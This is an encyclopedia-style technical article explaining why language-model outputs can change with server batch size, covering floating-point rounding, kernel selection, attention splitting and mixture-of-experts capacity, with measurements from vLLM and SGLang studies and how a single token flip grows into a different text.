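# Batch-size dependence of neural-network inference: causes, reproducibility and security

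## What a batch is and what it means for an output to depend on it

Batch-size dependence is the tendency of a neural network to give a different output for the same input when the number of other inputs in the same computation changes. The inputs that the model processes together in one pass form a batch. A question from another user that reaches the server at the same time can therefore change a language model's answer, even though the model is usually described as a function from a single text to scores for the next word. Usually the scores change only in digits far behind the decimal point, but occasionally a word changes, and with it all the text that follows. Anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation, or to check afterwards that a given model produced a given text, has to account for the batch size, which the user neither sets nor sees.

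### Why servers batch requests

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that a GPU (the type of chip that runs most such models) keeps in memory and has to read again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that an Nvidia H100, which reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, would need about 24 milliseconds per token just to read a model that filled its 80 gigabytes of memory. Because the weights are the same for every user, the GPU can read them once and apply them to many requests before reading them again.

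Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured how much energy batching saves. On an H100, generating one token with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, took 2.66 joules when the batch held a single request. Generating one token for each of 256 requests in a batch took 9.15 joules in total, or less than 0.04 joules per request. This saving explains why a busy provider will not serve requests one at a time.

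Each request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, stores intermediate results for it (the KV cache, short for keys and values) and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest one token per step, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. The phases load the chip very differently. Luo and colleagues measured a typical decode step at 6.7 milliseconds, nearly all of which did not depend on the number of tokens. A step that included the prefill of a 7,142-token input took 158 milliseconds.

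The simplest way to form batches is static batching: the server collects a group of requests, runs them together and accepts no more until all are finished. This suits an image classifier, where every input needs the same amount of work. Language-model answers vary widely in length, however, and *APEX* (2024) points out that a static batch holds up new requests until the longest answer is complete. Continuous batching removes this wait by letting requests join and leave the running batch between steps, so the batch size varies with load. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the method to Orca, a 2022 serving system, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes it as the standard in all modern serving systems.

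Under continuous batching, the other requests in a request's batch can change at every step, and a 500-token answer takes about 500 steps. When Luo and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from production services at its original speed, the conversation and agent workloads averaged 7 to 10 requests per step, with fewer in quiet minutes and more during bursts.

Batch size is also different from token count, so two batches of equal size can be quite different computations. Thirty requests in decode make a step of 30 tokens. If a new request arrives and the server adds 2,000 tokens of its prompt to the same step, the batch size is 31 and the token count is 2,030. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that mix the phases in this way, cutting long prompts into chunks so that they do not stall decode for other requests. Operators can cap batch size and token count separately.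 *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) lists a setting for each in vLLM and in SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines.

*Batch Prompting* (2023) describes putting several questions into one prompt. This differs from batching separate inputs, because the questions form a single input and the model processes all of them by design.

### Deterministic and batch-invariant

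At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the server uses these scores to pick the next token. It can draw at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen and a seed to fix the random numbers. Alternatively, it can always take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0. Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so many people assume it makes answers repeatable.

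Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, use a notation that makes it easy to see what this assumption leaves out. Slightly simplified, the output y of a request is

y = F(x, s; M, D; B)

where x is the prompt, s the sampling seed and M the model, meaning its code and weights. D is the deployment: the serving engine and its version, the type of GPU, the way the model is spread over several of them. B is the batch state, which covers the requests running alongside, the row that the request occupies in the batch, and how much of its prompt the server already holds in a cache. With continuous batching B is really a history, one entry per step.

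The distinction between D and B matters in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter a model's answers. An operator can record the number of GPUs and the GPU version once and keep them fixed, but the batch size changes within a few milliseconds.

Two definitions follow. A server is deterministic if the same x, s, M, D and B always give the same output bits. (To write F as a function at all is to assume this.) A server is batch-invariant if

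F(x, s; M, D; B) = F(x, s; M, D; B′) for all B and B′

so that one could strike B from the formula without loss. Batch invariance thus covers the number of other requests, their contents and the request's own place among them.

Determinism in this sense is a fairly safe assumption for language models. A GPU program can break it when many cores add to the same number in whatever order they finish, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a widely cited September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a language model's forward pass usually contains no such operation. The post instead attributes varying outputs to a lack of batch invariance.

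An example with invented numbers shows how an output can be repeatable for a fixed batch and still depend on batch size. A user sends a yes-or-no question at four in the morning, when the server has no other requests, and again at noon, when seven other requests share the batch. Decoding is greedy, and the two possible answers are nearly tied. When the request runs alone, the logits are 14.2500 for "yes" and 14.2422 for "no". In the batch of eight, the chip groups its additions differently, and the logits become 14.2422 for "yes" and 14.2500 for "no". In float16, a common 16-bit number format, values of this size are 0.0078 apart, so each logit has moved by the smallest possible step. The user gets "yes" at night and "no" at noon, and if they repeat the question through the day, the mix of answers looks random. But the operator can rerun the noon batch with the same eight requests and will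 get "no" every time.

Both are describing the same server correctly. The operator holds B fixed, and the user cannot. For the user B is a draw from the traffic, and the chance of receiving a particular answer is the share of traffic conditions that lead to it:

P(y) = Σ P(B), summed over all B for which F(x, s; M, D; B) = y

It follows that twenty identical replies at four in the morning are weak evidence about noon.

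Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, included the operator's check in their experiment. They ran text sequences of fixed length through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice individually and then once in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token was the same in both individual runs for all 32,640 predictions, but it changed in 62 of them (0.19%) when the sequences were batched. The repeated individual run rules out ordinary run-to-run variation as the cause of those changes.

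A fifth of a percent per token adds up over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. A kernel is the program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using SGLang's standard settings at three levels of load. The text of the model's solution changed between loads on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33.

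The amount of dependence a test finds varies with what it compares. The definition requires identical bits, which is the strictest standard. Xin and colleagues test for this by comparing the exact log-probabilities (logits rescaled to the logarithms of probabilities) of the first 16 output tokens. Comparing texts would miss a shift in the scores that happened not to change the chosen tokens.

The words "for all B" also matter, because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the same kind of model could look invariant at some combinations of batch size and sequence length but not at others. With sequences of 384 tokens, a batch of 32 left the gap between the top two logits the same at every position as when each sequence ran alone, but batches of 8 and 16 changed it at more than half of the positions. At 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed the gap, so a test at only that length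 would have wrongly suggested that the model was batch-invariant.

### Rounding dependence and functional dependence

The dependence described so far is rounding dependence, which would vanish if computers added numbers exactly. The order of the additions would then not matter, and the user in the example would have received the same answer at night and at noon. Functional dependence would remain even with exact arithmetic, because the function the model computes for one request takes other requests' data as an input.

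Mixture-of-experts models are the standard example of functional dependence. Their layers contain several sub-networks ("experts"), each token uses only a few of them, and some designs limit how many tokens each expert takes from a batch. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, note that tokens from different inputs then compete for the available places, so the model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single sequence. A token that loses its place goes through a different computation, so even exact arithmetic would not remove the dependence.

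The distinction between rounding and functional dependence determines which remedies can work. Xin and colleagues say that careful control of kernels can make inference batch-invariant, provided that each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input alone. Where this condition fails, the output will depend on the batch even with perfect kernels. The size of the effect also differs, because rounding changes a token only where the model was close to undecided, while functional dependence is not limited to such cases. In the rounding experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 changes occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3% of the predictions.

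Changing the number format is a rough way to tell rounding dependence from competition for expert places. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their test in three formats, the batch changed 320 top tokens in bfloat16, the coarsest, 45 in float16 and none in the much finer float32. Rounding dependence should shrink like this as precision rises, while competition should stay about the same.

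The table sorts the main mechanisms by kind. "Contents" means what is in the other requests, as opposed to how many there are.

| Mechanism | How other requests reach the output | Kind of dependence | Does batch size matter? | Do the contents matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel choice | The engine picks kernels and their settings by the shape of the batch, and the reduction order (the order and grouping of additions) changes with them | Rounding | Yes, often by way of the token count | Only the lengths of the requests |
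| Expert capacity | Tokens compete for a limited number of places in each expert | Functional | Yes, where the limit scales with the batch | Yes, they determine which experts fill up |
| Padding | Filler tokens bring the batch up to a standard size, or short requests up to the length of the longest | Rounding if the model ignores the filler completely, functional if it does not | Yes | Only the lengths of the requests |
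| Shared quantisation scales | The largest value in the batch sets how coarsely the chip stores everybody's values | Functional | Indirectly, since a larger batch is likelier to contain an extreme value | Yes |
| Batch statistics | A layer rescales each input by the mean and spread of the whole batch | Functional | Yes | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues describe engines that keep a recorded sequence of GPU operations for each of a few fixed sizes and pad smaller steps to fit, so a step with 31 tokens runs as a step of 32 with one dummy token. A mask is meant to keep the dummy token from affecting the real ones. If the mask works, padding can change the output only because the new shape affects rounding. Padding to a fixed size can even reduce the dependence on batch size, because steps of 31 and 32 tokens then run through the same kernels. If the mask is faulty, the dummy token's contents can also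 affect the output.

Quantisation divides numbers by a scale and stores them in a coarse format, often of 8 bits. The table classes the effects of a shared scale as functional, though they could reasonably be called rounding, because the program calculates the scale from other people's data and would still do so if every addition and multiplication were exact. Better kernels do not remove this dependence either. Xin and colleagues list scales that span the batch as a limit of their system, and say that batch-invariant serving in 8-bit formats needs a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

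The last two columns describe different experiments that people often confuse. One varies the number of neighbours in a batch, and the other keeps the number fixed and varies their content. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) ran both, measuring whether models still refused harmful requests. Varying the batch size changed a small number of refusals. Varying the content of the neighbours under continuous batching had no overall effect, as one would expect if kernel choice were the only mechanism. This null result is weak evidence, however, because the test could detect only shifts of 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could verify that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

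## How batch size changes the order of additions

Neural networks store most of their numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result to the digits available, so floating-point addition is not associative, and (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. Batch size can affect the total because it changes the order in which kernels add the terms.

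### What rounding does to a sum

Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The exact result of 256 + 1 falls halfway between two available numbers, 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. Now take the sum of 256, 1, 1 and −256, which is exactly 2. Adding from left to right gives 0:

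256 + 1 → 256, then 256 + 1 → 256, then 256 − 256 = 0

Adding each half separately and then combining the halves gives 1:

256 + 1 → 256 and 1 − 256 = −255, then 256 − 255 = 1

Real errors are far smaller, because kernels usually multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running total in float32, which has 24 significant bits. Near 256, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so both orders would give exactly 2. But no fixed number of bits makes addition associative. Thinking Machines Lab took the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001 and their negatives, and added them in 64-bit arithmetic after each of 10,000 shuffles. The exact total is 0, but the shuffled sums gave 102 different results.

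A kernel usually rounds its finished float32 total to bfloat16 for storage. This erases most of the differences caused by the order of addition, but it magnifies a few. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (Balusamy and Mohan, 2026) reports a case in Llama-3.2-3B where two orders gave totals about 0.000000002 apart. One total was exactly halfway between two neighboring bfloat16 numbers and the other was just below that point, so they rounded in opposite directions. The stored values were 0.00006 apart, about 33,000 times the original difference.

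### Random timing or changing shapes

A program that always adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so its outputs vary only if something changes the order.

The older explanation is that the order of additions varies because of timing. A GPU has many cores working in parallel (an H100 has 132), and they do not always finish in the same order. In an atomic addition, each core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but small delays, for instance in memory access, can change the order from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation in a research paper and in forum posts and called it the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis.

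In the Thinking Machines Lab post, lead author Horace He uses a short test to argue that combining floating-point numbers with parallel computation is not enough to randomise a result. The test multiplies two random matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 bfloat16 numbers on a GPU, repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and compares each result with the first. All of them match bit for bit, even though the multiplication uses floating-point numbers and many cores at once.

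The results match because an ordinary matrix multiplication does not need atomic additions. It consists of millions of separate sums, so each core can complete its own. Where several cores must share a sum, they can store their partial results in separate places, and a final step adds these by position instead of by time of arrival. Thinking Machines Lab says that avoiding atomic additions barely reduces the performance of most operations, which is why a typical forward pass (the computation that turns input into logits) contains none. Among the operations common in language models, it names only one where avoiding them reduces performance substantially: the backward pass of attention, which occurs in training.

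*Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes both designs as options for summing an array in CUB, NVIDIA's library of basic GPU routines. The version with atomic additions is typically faster, especially on small arrays, but repeated runs may give slightly different totals. The default version adds in a fixed tree, first within each thread, then across groups of threads, then across larger blocks, and finally across the chip. It guarantees the same bits for the same input on the same GPU, provided that the launch configuration (how many threads run and how the kernel groups them) is also the same. Kernels for language models commonly divide the work according to batch size, so changing the batch size can break this condition and change the result.

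Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect with a second test. It multiplies a single row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, then multiplies a batch of 2,048 rows, the first of which is that same row, by the same matrix. Only the number of rows changes, so the test isolates the cause. The two results for the shared row differ by as much as 1,669.25, and rerunning the script gives the same difference. The size of that number is misleading, because the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000 and the products largely cancel. A running sum can reach about a billion, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 64 apart, before ending at a total of about a million.

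He therefore attributes the varying answers mainly to server load, which sets the batch size. He expects the same variation from servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPU chips, not just GPUs.

The repeated multiplication shows that parallel arithmetic is not inherently random, but it covers only one operation at one size, so it cannot prove that every kernel in a model is deterministic. The post also obtained 1,000 identical texts with batch-invariant kernels. This does not show that the original kernels were deterministic, because replacing them would also have removed any atomic additions they contained. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism, but it takes this from the Thinking Machines Lab post and so adds little independent support. Tests of unmodified engines provide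 better evidence.

### How each operation responds to the batch

Engineers usually design a kernel so that one core computes a whole sum, because exchanging partial results between cores takes time. This works well when there are at least as many independent pieces of work as cores. A small batch may have fewer, and then it is faster to split each sum into parts, compute them on idle cores and combine the results. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where, without splitting, four rows supply enough work but a single row would leave most of the chip idle. In that case, a request's numbers are added in a different order when it runs alone than when it runs in a batch of four.

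Normalisation is the simplest operation to follow. In RMSNorm, a common form, the kernel divides each token's vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, which takes one sum per token. If each core handles one token, a larger batch gives each core several tokens to process in turn, and the order of additions within each sum stays the same. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a kernel may split each token's sum across several cores, which changes that order. The number of tokens can therefore affect the exact bits of the output only when the batch is small.

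Operations that act on each number separately, such as activation functions, involve no sums. Thinking Machines Lab treats them as batch-invariant, except in some CPU code that processes part of an array with different instructions from the rest.

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic. The input has M rows, one per token, and every output number is a sum of K products. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 × 128 makes only 64 tiles, which would occupy fewer than half of an H100's cores. To occupy more cores, the software can use smaller tiles or split each sum into parts, a method called split-K. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that the shape of the matrices determines whether a kernel splits the sums and into how many parts.

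LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that specialise a shared model for a task. To apply one, the engine first multiplies each token's long vector by a narrow matrix, which produces only 16 or 32 numbers per token and so leaves little work to run in parallel. Balusamy and Mohan report that vLLM splits these sums into 64 parts when the step has fewer than 128 token rows and into 8 parts when it has 128 or more. One extra token from another request can therefore change how the additions are grouped for every request in the step. In their measurements with one token, splitting the sums into 8 parts reduced the time for this multiplication from 14.16 to 4.08 microseconds.

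The choice of tile also affects how the chip adds. GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers in special circuits called tensor cores. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that on an Nvidia A100, each step adds eight products to the running total at once, and one instruction chains two such steps to cover 16 products. Software cannot change the order of additions inside an instruction, but it can choose a different instruction. An instruction built for 256 rows would leave most of its capacity unused on a batch of 32, so kernels for small batches use a smaller one. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the fastest kernels for a single row usually don't use tensor cores.

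Engines often leave these decisions to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, which selects a kernel based on the shape, number format and memory layout of the matrices. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its selections and had to catalogue them shape by shape. With most matrix kernels, the order of additions for a request depends only on the shape of the matrices, not on the request's row in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab names stream-K as an exception. This method splits the sums differently in different tiles to balance the load, so a request's bits can also depend on its position.

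In attention, the model compares the current token's query vector with a stored key for each earlier token and uses the results to form a weighted average of stored values. These sums get longer as the text grows. Kernels can keep the cores busy by dividing the stored keys and values into sections, called splits, and merging the partial results. Xin and colleagues found that FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, chooses both its number of splits and its tile width based on the batch. FlashInfer, another library of attention kernels, chooses the largest split size that still occupies every core.

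*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints the code that sets the number of splits in one attention kernel, taken from a study of kernels written by AI agents. The code multiplies the batch size by 8 to estimate the number of blocks of work, then chooses enough splits to reach a target of 528 blocks. For requests with long stored texts, this rule gives 9 splits for a batch of 8, 3 splits for a batch of 32, and 1 split for batches of 66 or more.

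The same code also divides the total amount of stored text by the number of requests. If the average falls below 32 pages (a page is a fixed-size block of the cache), the target drops from 528 to 264. Adding a short request to a batch of long ones, or replacing a long request with a short one, could therefore change the splitting for the whole batch. The formula uses only the lengths of the other requests, not their words. Bao and colleagues examined 83 released kernels that handle batches and confirmed that 19 were not batch-invariant.

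Large models also require sums across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of the weight matrices, so some results are split into partial sums on several GPUs. An operation called all-reduce adds these up and gives every GPU the total. Xin and colleagues found that the engine picks the all-reduce algorithm by the number of bytes the batch sends, which grows with the token count. If each token's vector holds 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, a decode step with 30 requests sends about half a megabyte, while a step that includes 2,000 tokens of a new prompt sends about 33 megabytes. With four GPUs, one algorithm might add the partial sums as ((a + b) + c) + d and another as (a + b) + (c + d).

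In mixture-of-experts models, engines run a layer's experts together in one fused kernel. Developers tune this kernel's settings, including its tile sizes, beforehand and store them in a table with a row for each of several token counts. The engine uses the row nearest to the current batch's token count. If a table had rows for 32 and 64 tokens, a batch of 40 tokens would use the 32-token row and a batch of 50 would use the 64-token row. SGLang's tuning grid has 1,920 possible configurations for each of 18 token counts.

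### Why prefill and decode differ

Prefill and decode give these kernels very different shapes. If all prompts have the same length, the number of rows in a matrix multiplication is

M = batch size × prompt length (prefill)

M = batch size (decode)

Eight prompts of 1,000 tokens each make 8,000 rows in prefill and then 8 rows at each decode step. The 8,000 rows are enough to keep every core busy, so adding a ninth prompt may well leave the kernel unchanged. With only 8 rows, the kernel needs other ways to keep the cores busy, and a few more requests can push the batch past a threshold where the kernel switches method. The same is true of attention, because prefill has many query vectors to spread over the cores and decode has only one per request.

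When a server mixes prefill and decode in one batch, a new request's prompt can affect requests that are already generating answers. In the earlier example of 30 requests in decode and 2,000 prompt tokens, wherever the engine processes all these tokens in one matrix multiplication, it picks a kernel for 2,030 rows rather than the 30 rows it would have without the new prompt.

The boundary between prefill and decoding also affects the order of additions. Some attention kernels sum over the stored keys and the new tokens separately. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, the kernel uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If the same 128 tokens are processed with an empty cache, it uses only four blocks, so the additions are grouped differently. Xin and colleagues also note that keys are grouped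 differently when a request prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 than when it prefills all 150. The split can depend on more than the request itself, because servers cut long prompts into chunks and reuse whatever is already in the cache.

### What kernel selection reads from the batch

Xin and colleagues traced how information about the batch reaches the choice of kernel. They wrote out the selection logic for each operation as a small program and analysed which inputs could influence which settings. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, the resulting graph contains 8,076 values and 26 final settings, only 3 of which depend on the batch. The fused expert kernel of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 16 settings that depend on the batch. Fixing one intermediate value, the token count that selects the row of the tuning table, fixes 14 of them. Because the batch affects the settings through very few values,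 its influence can be removed without replacing every kernel.

Changing a kernel's settings does not always change its output. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xin and colleagues found that all 18 tuned configurations of the expert kernel gave exactly the same results as the configuration SGLang uses in its deterministic mode, so the choice of configuration affected only speed. By contrast, two tile widths of the attention kernel FlashAttention-3 gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities when the vectors that attention compares had 64 entries. The two cases cannot be told apart from the source code, so someone has to run the kernels and compare their results. Testing every configuration is impractical, since FlashAttention-3 alone has 18,472 for one common vector length and number format, and measuring each once would take a four-GPU machine about 4.8 days.

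Cankaya found the same unpredictability when comparing a layer of Qwen3-4B run with cuBLAS and with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library of matrix kernels. With a text of 8,000 tokens on an A100, the two libraries produced identical bits at every stage. With 256 tokens on an L40, 37% of the results of one matrix multiplication differed, even though its inputs were identical.

The extent of batch dependence varies with the model, the engine and the GPU, because these determine which combination of kernels a server runs. Xin and colleagues ran up to 26 tests on each of several deployments, changing a request's neighbours, its row or the share of its prompt in the cache. Two of the tests changed nothing, as a check. A deployment failed a test if any bit in the log-probabilities changed, even if no word changed. With standard settings, Llama-3.1-70B failed 9 of 26 tests in SGLang and 19 of the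 24 applicable ones in vLLM, while Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 5 of 26 in SGLang and 2 of 23 in vLLM.

### Measurements on unmodified engines

Cankaya tested whether ordinary engines are deterministic by running vLLM and the Hugging Face Transformers library as shipped, without the settings that enforce determinism, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. The experiments compared log-probabilities and, for Transformers, the model's internal values, typically on prompts of 10,000 tokens. When comparing conditions in decode, Cankaya fed the model the same tokens each time, so that an early difference in wording could not make the rest of the text incomparable.

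Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the following stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the software, including the versions of the CUDA toolkit, PyTorch and the engine, and the attention kernel in use
- the quantisation format and the kernel that handles it
- the number of GPUs sharing each layer through tensor parallelism
- the batch size

The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families and used bfloat16, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They included mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, which Cankaya ran across several GPUs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. These results support He's claim much more broadly than a single repeated multiplication does, although some integer-quantised models were exceptions.

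Cankaya then changed individual conditions, with these results:

| Condition changed | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Another physical card of the same GPU type | None |
| Whole layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
| CUDA 12.8 replaced by 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 replaced by 12.1 | Internal values differ by 1–5% |
| GPU of another generation | Different bits |
| Different batch size | Usually different bits, but some groups of sizes agree |
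| Different tokens in the neighbouring requests | None |

In the batch-size experiments, Cankaya kept the first request the same and added others after it. Some batch sizes were equivalent. In some decode runs, for example, the first request got exactly the same output in a batch of 4 as in a batch of 5. Different prompts of equal length produced the same groups of equivalent batch sizes. Cankaya's explanation is that decode kernels process rows in convenient multiples, so neighbouring batch sizes can have the same order of additions.

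Longer text had opposite effects in the two phases. In prefill, the differences between batch sizes shrank as prompts grew. They disappeared at the larger batch sizes first, and above roughly 4,000 tokens batch size made no difference. In decode, longer text made the equivalent groups rarer, probably because attention can divide a longer stored text in more ways. A long prompt therefore does not prevent batch effects in the answer, because the model generates all but the first token of the answer in decode.

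The 4,000-token figure applies to Cankaya's set-up and is not a general threshold. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment on a much smaller model, the effect of batch size disappeared by 512 tokens. The total number of rows does not explain this, because 16 sequences of 384 tokens (6,144 rows) showed an effect and 8 sequences of 512 tokens (4,096 rows) did not.

The identity of the neighbours' tokens did not affect the first request in any of Cankaya's experiments. This is expected if the batch acts only through the shapes of the matrices, and it fits Kadadekar's null result from varying the neighbours' content. Under the conditions tested, it also rules out any leak of information from one request's words into another's output. However, Cankaya always observed the first request in the batch, so the result does not cover what happens when a request moves to a different row. In a mixture-of-experts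 model, the neighbours' words also determine how many tokens reach each expert, so shape and content are harder to separate.

The range of batch sizes tested was also limited. The sweep that Cankaya reports in most detail ran Qwen2.5-7B at nine batch sizes between 1 and 17, and a busy server may run much larger batches. Within the range tested, batch size was among the weaker influences on the bits of the results. Quantisation format and numerical precision changed the results most, followed by the attention kernel and then the type of GPU.

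### Kernels that do add in random order

Cankaya traced the exceptions among the integer-quantised models to atomic additions. Integer weights must be dequantised, or converted back into floating-point numbers, and some kernels combine this step with the matrix multiplication. Qwen3-8B in the 4-bit format GPTQ was deterministic with a kernel called Marlin. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on ExLlama, a kernel whose source code contains atomic additions, and repeated runs began to diverge. The model and format stayed the same, so the change of kernel caused the divergence. Kimi-K2-Thinking also gave varying results, which Cankaya attributed to the dequantisation of its 4-bit weights.

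LoRA adapters are the other known case. When vLLM 0.29 cuts an adapter's sums into parts, it combines the parts with atomic additions. Balusamy and Mohan recorded the inputs to 27,440 of these operations and replayed each one five times with the sums cut into 8 parts. In 97.61% of comparisons with the first replay, at least one bit had changed. They then wrote a kernel that also uses 8 parts but adds them in a fixed order, and it produced no differences.

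Both cases contradict He's statement that every kernel in a language model's forward pass is deterministic, but they are consistent with his narrower claim that no operation there requires atomic additions, since a deterministic kernel exists for each. The fixed-order LoRA kernel made requests only 1.69% slower on average.

Balusamy and Mohan's final experiment separates the effects of random timing and batch size. They ran 64 mathematics problems through Llama-3.2-3B at batch sizes of 1, 16, 32 and 64, generating 150 tokens each time. With atomic additions, 38% of the outputs changed between repeated runs at the same batch size. With the fixed-order kernel, none did, but 39% of the outputs at the larger batch sizes differed from those at batch size 1. The server in the earlier yes-or-no example would give the same answer if its operator reran the noon batch with the same eight requests,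 but a server that uses the atomic kernel might not.

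## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences between batches don't change the generated text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a small change in the logits matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If a token does change, the model continues from different text, and every later token can change too.

### Near ties

Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the best and second-best tokens when a request runs alone, and that in a larger batch rounding shifts them by e₁ and e₂. The second token overtakes the first if

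e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that rounding changes the model's choice exactly when it raises some other token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. A shift that both tokens share has no effect. If rounding moves no logit by more than ε, the choice can change only when the gap between the top two logits is less than 2ε.

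The number format makes this less smooth than the formula suggests. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose two tokens have logits of 18.19 and 18.18 before storage. The halfway point between the bfloat16 values 18.125 and 18.25 is 18.1875, so the first logit rounds up to 18.25 and the second rounds down to 18.125. Storage has widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.125. If another batch size lowers the first logit by 0.005, to 18.185, it also rounds to 18.125 and the two tokens tie. The program then breaks the tie by a rule unrelated to the text, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If the second logit also rises by 0.01, to 18.19, it rounds to 18.25 and the second token has the higher stored logit.

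*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025; also titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) reports a similar real case, with the token probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question diverge. The model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in the other. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the logits differed by 0.125 in the first answer and by almost zero in the second.

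In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) examined many such points using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running in bfloat16. The model answered 150 questions, writing up to 128 tokens each, first one at a time and then under three other conditions, including a batch of four. The text diverged from the single-request version in 296 cases. In 39.2% of these, the top two logits in the single-request run were exactly equal where the texts diverged, compared with 1.5% of all positions. The gap between the top two logits at these points was never larger than 0.375, or three steps, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12.

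A near tie does not guarantee a change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found changes only at gaps below 0.05, and even there the batch changed the top token in just 4.4% of cases.

Token changes are therefore rare at any single step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched decoding with a batch-invariant reference on five models and three benchmarks. Token flips, where the two runs chose different tokens after identical text, occurred at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of the models, the reference's token was always among the batched run's top three. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length, about 10% of token flips involved a token ranked below fiftieth. A near tie between the leading tokens cannot explain those flips.

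### From one token to a different text

After a token flip, two runs are no longer doing the same computation with different rounding, because they are continuing different texts.

Thinking Machines Lab collected 1,000 greedy completions from Qwen3-235B for the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. There were 80 distinct texts in total, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Most of the variety arose after the 103rd token, since at least 72 of the 80 texts must have come from the 992 completions that still agreed there. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, so it shows how far completions can diverge but not how often they do in general.

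Long texts appear to diverge because they contain more steps at which a token can flip. Chu and colleagues compared the keys and values that the model stores for each token with those of the reference run. The difference stayed level until the first token flip and then jumped, by a factor of 41 for the keys in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On this evidence, a later step is no more likely to flip a token than an early one. This differs from the account by Yuan and colleagues, in which small errors accumulate during generation.

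If every step has the same probability p of a token flip, a text of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and diverges with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates that Chu and colleagues measured.

| Tokens generated | Chance of divergence at p = 0.3% | Chance of divergence at p = 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% |
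| 100 | 26% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

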